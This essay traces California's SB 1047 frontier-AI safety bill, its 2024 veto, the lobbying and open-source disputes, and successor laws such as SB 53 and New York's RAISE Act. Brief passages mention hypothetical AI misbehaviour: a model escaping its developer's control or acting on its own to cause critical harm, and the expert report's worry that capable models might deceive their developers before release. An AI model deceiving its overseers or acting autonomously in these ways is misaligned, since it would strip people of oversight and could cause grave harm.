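# Assessments of Scott Wiener's SB 1047 Fight and Its Legacy for AI Policy

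## The bill, the debate and the veto, 2023–2024

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the most expensive AI models and made them answerable to the state's attorney general. Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represented San Francisco in the state senate, wrote it. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Journalists, policy analysts and the participants have argued since then about why it failed and what effect it had. Much of that argument is about what the bill required, how popular it was and whether Newsom's stated reasons were sound.

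### From the salons to the governor's desk

A year after the veto, Wiener described the bill's origins on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He said that AI lab employees and startup founders had asked him to talk about safety, and that he then attended dinners and salons in San Francisco, where people worried that the public was relying on non-binding pledges from the labs. In September 2023 he published an outline, SB 294, as an "intent bill", which announces planned legislation without the working rules. By his account, he texted the link to venture capitalists and technology executives, including some he expected to dislike it, and heard almost nothing back. Critics later accused him of drafting in secret with safety advocates, but the outline was public five months before the bill.

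Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside organizations that help shape and promote it. Wiener's office named three in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California, a progressive economic organization. Wiener would have preferred a federal law, and told CalMatters (2024) that he probably would not have proposed the bill if Congress had acted.

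The state senate approved the bill 32–1 in May, according to the June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Wiener remembered the first three months as nearly silent. The fight began when some popular accounts on X that favor faster AI development attacked the bill. He amended the text repeatedly over the summer, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists new versions dated June 5, June 20, July 3, August 19 and August 22.

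The official record has SB 1047 passing the California State Assembly 48–16 on August 28, 2024, and the Senate then accepting the Assembly's amendments 30–9, but other accounts give different counts. The Assembly figure comes from the *Assembly Journal* (2024), which lists members' votes by name. Wiener's office announced 49–15 that day in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and the Los Angeles Times reported 41–9 in *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). The Senate figure comes from the bill history reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, but the presiding officer announced 29–9, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Floor*. Late vote changes probably explain most of these differences. The Journal for August 28 records a member switching from aye to no on a different bill by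 unanimous consent, and a single switch like that would turn 49–15 into 48–16.

### What the final text required

The bill concerned frontier models, the AI models that are among the most capable and most expensive to train at a given time. It defined a "covered model" as one that both used more than 10^26 computing operations in training and cost more than $100 million to train. A company that fine-tuned another developer's covered model, or trained it further on new data, took over responsibility from the original developer only if it spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operation counts but not the dollar amounts. When Wiener introduced the bill, his office said that a system at the threshold would be substantially more powerful than any then in existence.

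The duties aimed at "critical harm". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter who went through the near-final wording clause by clause in *Guide to SB 1047*, published as thezvi, quoted the definition. It had four branches:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
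- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human supervision, in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did them;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections against theft and misuse, and a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out tests for dangerous capabilities and state its requirements precisely enough for an outsider to check compliance. The developer had to follow it, publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general the full version on request. Mowshowitz later summarized most of these requirements in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* as having a policy, telling the public what it is and following it.

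The legal standard behind the protocol was reasonable care, the ordinary negligence test of whether someone took the precautions a prudent person would take. Developers did not have to prove that a model was safe. In a lawsuit, the court would have considered the protocol's quality and whether the developer had followed it.

Developers also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting training and switching off every copy under their control. They had no duty to shut down copies that other people had downloaded. This mattered for open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run and modify them.

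Starting in 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each year whether the developer was complying. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. The definition covered the theft or escape of a model's parameters, a critical failure of the controls on it, and a model acting on its own rather than at a user's request, but only if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Employees who reported dangers would have been protected from retaliation. Companies renting out very large computing clusters would have had to identify their biggest customers.

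Only the attorney general could enforce the safety duties. For a violation that led to harm or an imminent threat, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for later violations, plus damages. Without such harm or threat, the attorney general could ask a court to order a careless developer to change its conduct.

The bill would also have set up CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, startups and community groups that cannot afford large-scale computing. CalCompute had little to do with catastrophic risk. Scott Alexander, another supporter, wrote in a political history of the bill on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the idea came from Economic Security California's side of the coalition.

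Wiener told Frazier and Rozenshtein in 2025 that SB 1047 had been "a liability law". Mowshowitz argued that the main novelty was the plan developers would have to publish, because a developer whose negligence caused a catastrophe would already face ruinous lawsuits under existing law. The two descriptions are compatible, since the plan would have become evidence in such a lawsuit, but they lead to different views of how much California lost with the veto.

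### What the amendments changed

The bill that reached Newsom was much weaker than the spring version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

| | March 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million |
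| Core duty | Certify before training that dangerous capabilities can be ruled out, or adopt safeguards | Take reasonable care against unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| False certification | Perjury | No perjury penalty |
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division | Nine-member board within an existing agency |
| Fines | Up to 10% of development cost, then 30% | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, only after harm or imminent risk |
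| Pricing | Public, uniform price schedules | Requirement removed |

The bill was amended in two rounds. The first followed the attacks on X and dealt with open-source models and the shutdown requirement. Wiener described it as a response to open-source developers. The second came in August, when the Assembly's appropriations committee took up the bill. The AI company Anthropic had proposed many of the August changes as conditions for its support. These amendments dropped the planned division and the perjury penalty, and replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard with reasonable care. They also set the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, so that a small company adapting someone else's model could be sure it was exempt.

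Supporters disagreed about how much the August changes weakened the bill. Mowshowitz thought many of them were plain improvements and the rest tolerable compromises. Ari Kagan, co-founder of the AI toolmaker Momentum, told CalMatters that losing the division weakened the bill, though he still wanted it passed. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the industry, told KQED, in *California Blinks*, that the bill had been "watered down" until its value was mainly symbolic. The changes made fines depend on harm or imminent risk but kept the attorney general's power to seek a court order, so KQED overstated the cut when it reported that Wiener had removed the power to sue over negligent practices before a catastrophe.

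### What Californians told pollsters

Both sides claimed public support. Opponents released a poll that Alexander called biased. He gave only a caricature of its question, in which respondents hear about devastated innovation and a giant bureaucracy before being asked for their view. People from both sides then agreed on a neutral wording, and Californians polled with it favored the bill by 62% to 25%. Alexander reported strong support among Democrats, Republicans and technology workers.

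In the 2025 interview, Wiener said that polling, "including polling that was done jointly by supporters and opponents", showed support "pushing 80%". The joint poll found support nearly twenty points lower. The higher figure may come from a question that supporters wrote alone, or he may have misremembered; in the same interview he attributed a remark about the bill creating its own weather system to the veto message, which does not contain it.

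Few respondents can have known the bill before the pollster described it, so they were largely judging the description. A question about making companies test dangerous products will get more support than one that also mentions the costs, and one that dwells on the costs will get less. The 62–25 result is the best evidence available because neither side controlled the wording, but it is still a reaction to a one-paragraph description. Frazier compared polling on AI to asking people whether quasars will end the world, because nobody knows but it sounds scary. Wiener granted that AI mattered less to voters than housing or health care, which may help explain why a governor could veto a bill with a 37-point lead.

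### Newsom's reasons

The bill reached Newsom on September 9, and he took nearly all the time he had to decide, while technology investors, AI companies, members of Congress and Hollywood actors lobbied him. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted much of Wiener's case but objected to the bill's design. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, that developers should have to adopt safety protocols, and that the state might have to act without Congress.

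Governor Gavin Newsom's main objection was that a model's size is a poor proxy for its danger. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", he wrote, and a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill did not distinguish high-risk settings from trivial ones, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted rules that were based on empirical evidence and could keep pace with the technology.

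Alexander thought Newsom's first reason was insincere. He pointed out that opponents had spent months warning that the bill might cover small models, and that supporters had added guarantees that it would not. He said nobody had opposed the bill for regulating too few small models. This seems about right as a description of the lobbying, but it isn't an adequate answer to Newsom, because a threshold can be badly placed even if nobody has complained about it.

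The March version of the bill covered not only models above the size threshold but also any model likely to perform as well as one above it. That clause would have met part of Newsom's objection, but it was gone by August. The sponsors had therefore once shared some of his concern, and the final bill was narrower partly because its critics had demanded certainty. His point about adaptability also had some force, because the dollar amounts were fixed and no agency could have extended the law to a cheap but dangerous model without a new statute. But the bill's duties began before training, when a developer knows its budget and can only guess at what the model will be able to do, so cost and computing power were crude measures that were at least available in time.

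In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener replied that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. One of Alexander's sources offered a reading that removes the contradiction, which is that Newsom wanted to regulate uses instead of models. A rule about uses could cover a small model that makes medical decisions and leave alone a large one that drafts emails. If a law firm's supplier adapted a general model for paralegal work, most of the responsibility would fall on the supplier. This reading fits Newsom's complaint about "basic functions" and the more than a dozen narrower AI bills he signed that month.

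Rules about uses do not fit the harms in SB 1047. Alexander asked who would be responsible if terrorists adapted a published model to build a weapon, since a group like al-Qaeda was unlikely to comply with California regulations. The same problem arises when someone steals a model or when a model acts without instructions. In those cases there is no law-abiding user to regulate, and the developer is the only party left that the state can reach. Rules about uses would do more to address discrimination, privacy violations or bad medical advice, which were not the subject of the bill.

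Newsom's demand for evidence is harder to assess. Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, and cited the leading researchers who had helped to write it. They had real expertise, but they could not provide a record of harm from models of a size that nobody had built when the bill was introduced. Newsom had already rejected waiting for such a record, but he did not specify what lesser evidence would have been enough. Wiener also said that the governor's office had raised none of this while he could still amend the bill. The legislature did not override the veto, and Newsom convened a group of experts, who took up the question of evidence.

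## First assessments: lobbying and the open-source dispute, 2024–2025

Most of the people who first explained the defeat of SB 1047 had taken a side. Scott Alexander and the journalists Shakeel Hashim and Garrison Lovely supported the bill, and all three put much of the blame on rich investors and false claims. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, had opposed it since the day it appeared and thought Newsom was wise to veto it. Michaël Trazzi, who made a half-hour documentary about the bill, leaned toward its supporters but credited many opponents with sincere concerns. During the campaign Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he "did not appreciate how toxic the division is", and compared the two camps to the rival gangs in *West Side Story*.

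### Where the AI companies stood

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, although all three had promised governments that they would test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. In *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024), Lovely took this as evidence that the companies stopped wanting regulation once someone proposed it. OpenAI said it objected because serious AI risks were a national security matter for the federal government. In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Wiener pointed out that the company had not criticized any of the bill's provisions.

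The charge of hypocrisy is partly fair. A company that makes a voluntary promise also decides whether it has kept it, and SB 1047 would have given auditors, the attorney general and the courts a say. A company could intend to run the tests and still not want to defend them to a jury. But OpenAI argued instead about which government should regulate, when, as KQED reported, no bill of comparable scope had left any committee in Congress.

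Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains large models, backed the bill in a post. *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*, from Pluribus News, described the endorsement as tepid. Trazzi attributed it to Musk's connection with Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety and advised xAI. Accounts of Microsoft's position conflict. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, who welcomed the veto, listed the company among the bill's opponents in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies* (2024), but a Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral and preferred a national law.

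Anthropic first sent Wiener a "support if amended" letter, which Ball called California's polite way of saying "oppose". It mainly asked for the bill to replace enforcement before any harm with what it called a deterrence model, in which companies would write their own safety plans and a company would share liability for a catastrophe if its plan fell short of best practice in a way that contributed. It also had smaller complaints, such as that the whistleblower rules would have covered its janitors. After Wiener adopted many of the changes, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs".

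Trazzi attributed this to pressure from two sides. He said safety-minded employees wanted Anthropic to support the bill, while Amazon, a major investor, disliked the rule that cloud providers must identify their largest customers, so the company took a middle position to please both. There is some outside support for the claim about employees. Lovely and Hashim, in *Lies and deception*, counted over a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic who backed the bill. The claim about Amazon is harder to test. The customer rule was still in the bill when Anthropic gave its qualified approval, so Amazon's objection cannot have been decisive. Anthropic had also given detailed reasons of its own for wanting a different bill, and those could explain its lukewarm letter without pressure from Amazon.

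The split among the companies matters because many opponents called the bill regulatory capture, meaning that large labs were using regulation to shut out smaller rivals. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that opposition from three of the biggest labs proved this exactly wrong. Their opposition does refute the idea that those labs were behind the bill, but it doesn't show that the bill would have been harmless to competition, since a company can oppose a rule that would hurt its rivals more. The law professor Kevin Frazier raised a different worry in *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), a podcast recorded days after the veto. He thought that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had too large a part in shaping the bill and the debate about it. Anthropic's amendments support his point about influence. But they mostly weakened the bill, and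 the same round of changes gave small companies a firmer exemption, which doesn't fit the claim that the bill was meant to shut them out.

### The campaign and its claims

More than 150 organizations and individuals opposed the bill, over three times as many as supported it, according to a legislative tally that Pluribus News cited. The count is a better measure of how well each side organized than of overall opinion, because venture capital firms can call on the companies they fund. ITPro reported in *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* that over 140 companies signed a single letter from the startup accelerator Y Combinator.

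The loudest opponent was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Trazzi traced its talking points through the writing of Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, then a letter from members of Congress, then a statement by former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. Hashim and Lovely had described the same chain in August 2024 and extended it to OpenAI. The later links are easy to document, because Pelosi cited both Li and the members of Congress, and OpenAI then cited all the politicians. The link from a16z to Li is an inference. Li made claims that a16z had made earlier, and the firm had invested in her startup, which her Fortune op-ed did not disclose. But she is an expert in the field and could have reached her view independently.

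Eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives signed the letter, which went to Newsom on August 15. The signers, listed in a later letter from House Science Committee Democrats, were Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Luis Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and Scott Peters. Lofgren had already sent Wiener a letter of her own. In it, also published by the committee's Democrats, she cited academic research on open models and a federal report, so she was not relying on a16z alone. She warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold their models from California. Incorporating elsewhere would not have helped them, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. Withholding models was a more realistic threat, and Meta had recently done it in Europe. Wiener answered, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*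 (2024), that her letter was the first he had heard of her concerns.

Supporters of the bill looked for hidden motives behind Lofgren's and Pelosi's opposition. Lofgren's daughter worked on Google's legal team, Pelosi's household had a large position in the chipmaker Nvidia, and people expected Pelosi's daughter to run against Wiener for her mother's seat. These facts are grounds for suspicion, but they don't show why either politician opposed the bill. Ball agreed that it was abnormal for federal politicians to attack a state bill, but his explanation was simpler. He argued that the bill would have reached practically every AI company in the world, so it was close to a federal law.

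Some of the campaign's claims were false. The Y Combinator letter warned that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Earlier versions of the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. But Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement, so an honest mistake would not have qualified. a16z's narrower claim, that developers could be jailed for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new state agency, was defensible if "misrepresenting" meant lying.

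a16z also claimed that developers would have to prove that their models could not possibly be used for harm. The text at the time asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. The members of Congress wrote that firms would have to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist. In the enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), developers only had to "consider" such guidance.

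The "kill switch" claim is less clear-cut. Li wrote that the shutdown requirement would devastate open-source AI because nobody can switch off a model that other people have downloaded. Hashim, Lovely and Trazzi all called this false. Brookings was more careful and, on this point, more convincing. A June amendment had limited the shutdown duty for "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies as well as altered ones, to those "controlled by a developer". But the duty for "a covered model" had no such limit, so it seemed to include published models too. Li had misread the bill's intention, but it isn't clear that she had misread its text. The final amendments added the missing limit, which made the claim wrong.

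Alexander also used stock prices to test the prediction that the bill would cripple the industry. The day before the veto, prediction markets put the bill's chance of becoming law at 33%, so the veto should have raised AI stocks by about a third of the damage investors expected the law to do. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq index. This is good evidence that the bill would not have been a disaster for the largest companies. It has little bearing on open-weight models, because companies that sell access to their models might well have gained if Meta had stopped giving its models away.

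### Newsom and his donors

Hashim headlined his assessment in his newsletter, Transformer, *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. Alexander agreed and singled out Ron Conway, an investor who helped organize the technology industry against the 2021 campaign to recall Newsom and gave $200,000 to defeat it. Both writers said Conway had lobbied against SB 1047, though Alexander qualified the claim with "apparently" and Hashim with "reportedly". Hashim added that Conway had "seemingly" threatened to ruin Wiener's career. a16z's connection to the governor is better documented. The firm hired Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant, as a lobbyist.

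So opponents had access to Newsom, who had reasons to be grateful to at least one of them. Neither writer reports what Conway said to Newsom or anything Newsom said about him. Conway's motive is also unclear. Alexander admitted he didn't fully understand it, and Conway held stakes in both OpenAI, which opposed the bill, and Anthropic, which ended up mildly in favor.

Newsom's own view of the technology industry could also explain the veto. Adam Kovacevich, who heads an industry group that opposed the bill, predicted the veto on the grounds that Newsom saw technology as the crown jewel of the state's economy. A governor with that view might have vetoed the bill even if Conway had never called. The donors may have strengthened a preference that Newsom already had, but the evidence does not establish that they bought the veto.

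### Liability for open-weight models

The most serious objection to the final bill concerned liability, and it remained after the kill-switch dispute ended. If Meta had trained a model above the bill's thresholds and published the weights, anyone could have removed its safeguards. According to Brookings, this took about 45 minutes and less than $2.50 for the open models of 2024. If someone then used the altered model to cause a catastrophe, the attorney general could have sued Meta on the theory that its release had "materially enabled" the harm. The court would have asked whether Meta had taken reasonable care, and Meta could hardly have claimed that it didn't expect people to remove the safeguards.

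OpenAI would have been in a better position with an equally capable closed model, because it can see what users ask for and cut them off. Meta cannot monitor or recall a model that it has published. As Ball explained on the podcast, people can modify such a model and build it into other software in more ways than anyone could test. Open-source developers normally protect themselves with a license that disclaims liability, but the bill would have voided contract terms that waived or shifted liability for violations. Meta would also have had to tell the attorney general every year how its safety protocol might prove insufficient, and Ball expected the state to use such statements against open developers. A cautious legal department would have been safest keeping the weights private. Trazzi, who rejected the kill-switch claims, accepted that the bill would have discouraged Meta from publishing.

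It is hard to say how strong this effect would have been. The clause on fine-tuned copies is badly drafted, and read literally it covers only copies whose fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Meta's legal exposure would not have depended on that clause, because Meta would have had to account for later modifications in its testing and would have been answerable for what its own model enabled. But Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, that a developer would not be liable if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. Brookings added that negligence law already applied to a careless release, so only the legal risk the bill added counts against it. That included a well-funded public prosecutor, new fines and a written safety plan for the court to examine.

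Ball feared that the result would effectively be strict liability, where a developer is liable for harm however careful it has been. He overstated the risk, because reasonable care would still have been a defense. His stronger underlying complaint was that nobody yet knew what reasonable care with a frontier model involved, so a company deciding whether to publish one would have had to guess.

The amendments answered most fears about people who adapt models. In the May version, someone could alter a model indefinitely and leave the original developer responsible. The final text ended that with a fine-tuning threshold, which did not count tuning done by others before a model's release. a16z's reply to Wiener, *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), said that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", which Brookings called a misreading. The reply is dated August 2, about two weeks before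 the amendments fixed the threshold at $10 million.

These exemptions did not reassure many startup founders. Their worry made sense because they build products on models that larger companies give away, so the bill could hurt them without applying to them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said, "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die." Trazzi met many founders at a party celebrating the veto and became convinced that their concern for open source was genuine. a16z had invested in some of these companies, and also in OpenAI, but the founders had a real stake in free models whatever the firm's motives.

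### Too much or too little

Ball argued more broadly that the state should act on known facts, and that nobody had shown frontier models to be dangerous enough. *SB 1047 is Amended*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, asked readers to imagine a 1984 law that made computer manufacturers legally responsible for any major harm done with a computer. Bailey made a similar comparison with carmakers and accidents. Neither analogy quite fits, because SB 1047 required carelessness as well as harm for liability, and carmakers can be held liable for dangerous designs.

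Ball conceded that if models became so dangerous that publishing them untested was wildly irresponsible, a bill like this would be among the lightest ways to respond. Much of his disagreement with the bill's supporters was therefore about when that point would come and whether to legislate before it did. He also objected that the state's safety guidance would become binding in practice, whatever its legal status, and that companies that had worked with the federal government on weapons-related tests might have to give California classified information.

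Other critics thought the bill too weak. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whom Trazzi interviewed, wanted strict liability and punitive damages. The final text allowed punitive damages only under California's ordinary rule, which reserves them for malice, oppression or fraud. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) wrote *California SB 1047* for the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for disclosure of AI training data. They had admired the original bill but now asked whether lobbyists had turned a watchdog into a lapdog. They compared the result to suing an oil company only after the spill. Like several press accounts, this comparison left out the attorney general's power to seek a court order before any harm occurred, although the bar for such an order was high. They also feared that legislators would pass the weak version and consider the problem solved, but the veto made that impossible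 to test.

### Advice for the next bill

The two sides disagreed about how the fight started. a16z's Anjney Midha said that founders and investors felt "blindsided". Wiener told Frazier and Rozenshtein in 2025 that, besides publishing his 2023 outline, he had sent drafts of SB 1047 to people who later opposed it. Some didn't respond, and others told him it looked reasonable. He would not name them, so nobody can check this. He also recalled that the first three months were nearly silent, which is not quite right. Ball stayed up until 1 a.m. reading the bill when it came out and published a long attack on it. Ball thought many of the accusations against Wiener were unfair, but he complained that Wiener had resisted changes to the core of the bill until the very end, so critics spent months repeating themselves.

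The most systematic advice came from Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. They were sympathetic to regulation and drew four lessons:

- Both sides should spell out the trade-off between innovation and safety. Opponents should state how likely and how severe they think the harms are, and supporters how far they would go in restricting models.
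- Future bills should keep the approach of "trust but verify", in which companies choose their own methods but must meet a minimum standard of openness and diligence.
- The debate should start from existing law, because developers already have a duty to take reasonable care.
- Less noticed parts of the bill, such as outside audits and annual compliance statements, deserve another look.

Kohler and Klaus also thought the drafters had caused some of the trouble themselves by including unnecessary perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language. If existing law already imposed the duty of care, as they argued, the bill was less radical than its opponents claimed, and California lost less from the veto than the bill's supporters believed.

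In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball advised breaking the bill into pieces. He thought audits, whistleblower protection or transparency rules might each win broad support if proposed separately. Some supporters were considering the opposite, which worried him. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had asked whether people concerned about catastrophe should join a "popular front" for one large bill that also covered the concerns of unions, actors and AI ethics groups. Ball called this an "unholy alliance" and warned that it would turn the safety movement into a general campaign against technology. Encode Justice had already moved the SB 1047 campaign in that direction by recruiting more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, some of whom dismissed catastrophic risk altogether.

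Alexander was more tempted. He had expected the left to reject people like him, and was surprised by friendly coverage in the socialist magazines *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs*. He acknowledged that the *Jacobin* article was weak evidence, because Lovely, who wrote it, already belonged to both camps. He was also skeptical of Ball's offer. He argued that supporters had already weakened the bill and the industry had ignored the concessions, so Ball needed to show that a smaller bill would satisfy some opponents. Wiener's next bill tested this, because it began with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, CalCompute and the whistleblower protections.

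## SB 53, other state laws and the 2026 OpenAI incident

When Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, it contained nothing about safety plans or incident reports. The experts Newsom had convened after the veto were still studying those subjects. Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) on June 17.

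The report endorsed no particular bill. It recommended that developers disclose their risks and precautions, that outsiders check them, and that companies report serious incidents to the state. It also recommended legal protection for employees and contractors who raised concerns. The report partly agreed with Newsom about thresholds, calling any single measure inadequate and recommending that lawmakers be able to replace the measure itself as well as the number. It gave him less support on the evidence for weapons risks and loss of control, which it found had grown in the three months since the group's draft. It also said that oversight should cover companies' internal testing, because capable models might deceive their developers before release.

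Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called it ironic that these recommendations mostly mirrored what Newsom had just vetoed. The recommendations did match SB 1047 on disclosure, outside checks and whistleblower protection, but the group said almost nothing about legal liability, which Wiener considered the core of the bill.

### How SB 53 grew and shrank

Wiener added disclosure duties on July 9 and announced them in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The largest developers would have to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The summer version also required independent audits from 2030. Then, in late August and early September, legislators cut it back. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) listed the changes,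 which it said answered opponents' concerns:

- The audits disappeared.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue at which the strictest duties begin rose from $100 million to $500 million a year.
- Several kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection.
- The attorney general lost the power to adjust which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology may only recommend changes to the legislature.

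Nobody has claimed responsibility for these edits. When the nonprofit newsroom San Francisco Public Press asked, Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his office said it was "unable to answer". His spokesman said the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics had taken part in the discussions. Newsom's office was therefore involved in the talks before the audits were cut, although his own experts had recommended outside verification. There is no public evidence that Newsom's office asked for the cut.

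Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047.

### Disclosure instead of liability

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The enacted text, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also requires a public report with each new model. About every three months, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The developer may not make materially false statements about any of this.

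SB 1047 would have let courts judge whether a developer's precautions were reasonable. SB 53 mainly requires developers to do what they promised, so a company with a modest plan can comply by following it. Developers can still be held liable in ordinary lawsuits, and Transformer pointed out that published plans could help judges decide what counts as reasonable care in those cases. California kept the requirement for a published plan, which Mowshowitz had considered SB 1047's main novelty, but gave up that bill's new grounds for the attorney general to sue.

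This suited Anthropic, which had asked in 2024 for companies to write their own safety plans. It gave Wiener's office technical help and endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, saying it preferred disclosure to SB 1047's more prescriptive approach. It also argued that without a legal requirement, competition could push labs to cut back their voluntary safety work. That argument could still be right even though a company that already publishes its plans has a commercial interest in making its rivals do the same.

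Dean Ball, who had recently left a job as a White House AI adviser, told Transformer that SB 53 would not calm the public's main fears about AI but might still be worth doing, especially without coherent federal leadership. This partly answers Scott Alexander's question about whether a smaller bill would satisfy any of SB 1047's opponents, since SB 53 satisfied Ball but not the Chamber of Progress or the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which the Assembly committee listed as opponents. OpenAI asked Newsom to exempt companies that complied with certain federal or European arrangements. Still, the opposition was quieter than it had been to SB 1047, and the bill became law.

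The libertarian Reason Foundation, in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, praised SB 53 for building rules around demonstrated risks and leaving companies room to experiment. The Public Press called the law weakened because it had no audits, its fines were small, and the state had no right to inspect what companies redacted from their plans, a right the attorney general would have had under SB 1047. The advocacy group ARI, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), made a similar complaint about verification, noting that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's verdict that the law "does a little, not enough".

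These criticisms are sound, but the Public Press overstated two others. It calculated that a $1 million fine for an event that killed 50 people came to $20,000 per life. But the fine is for breaking SB 53's own rules, and victims can still sue for damages. A later Public Press article on whistleblowers described employees as unprotected until harm occurs. According to the Assembly committee's summary, the law protects covered employees who reasonably believe that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. The law's real weakness is that it covers only employees whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents.

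### What other states borrowed

The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed before California enacted SB 53, included fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenses. The super PAC Leading the Future and OpenAI lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to align it with SB 53. City & State New York, as quoted by the Public Press, reported that her draft amendment replaced the whole bill with language "taken nearly verbatim" from the California law. The sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, resisted. The agreement Hochul announced in December 2025 kept a 72-hour reporting deadline but cut the fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Public Press was therefore only partly right to conclude that the sponsors had preserved the bill's stronger provisions.

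Illinois and California then turned to outside verification. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers the laws on this subject in its study of bodies that states would license to check AI systems.

| Law | Main duty | Who or what it covers | Audit and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Reasonable care, safety protocol, shutdown capability, incident reports | Models over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Annual audit from 2026; fines up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, after harm or imminent risk |
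| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Publish and follow a safety plan; report critical safety incidents | Models over 10^26 operations; strictest duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue | No required audit; fines up to $1 million |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | No required audit; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million |
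| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Framework similar to SB 53, with outside checks | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| SB 813 (California, 2026) | State designates qualified verification bodies | Bodies that evaluate AI models and systems | Verification is voluntary, so developers face no penalty for going without it |

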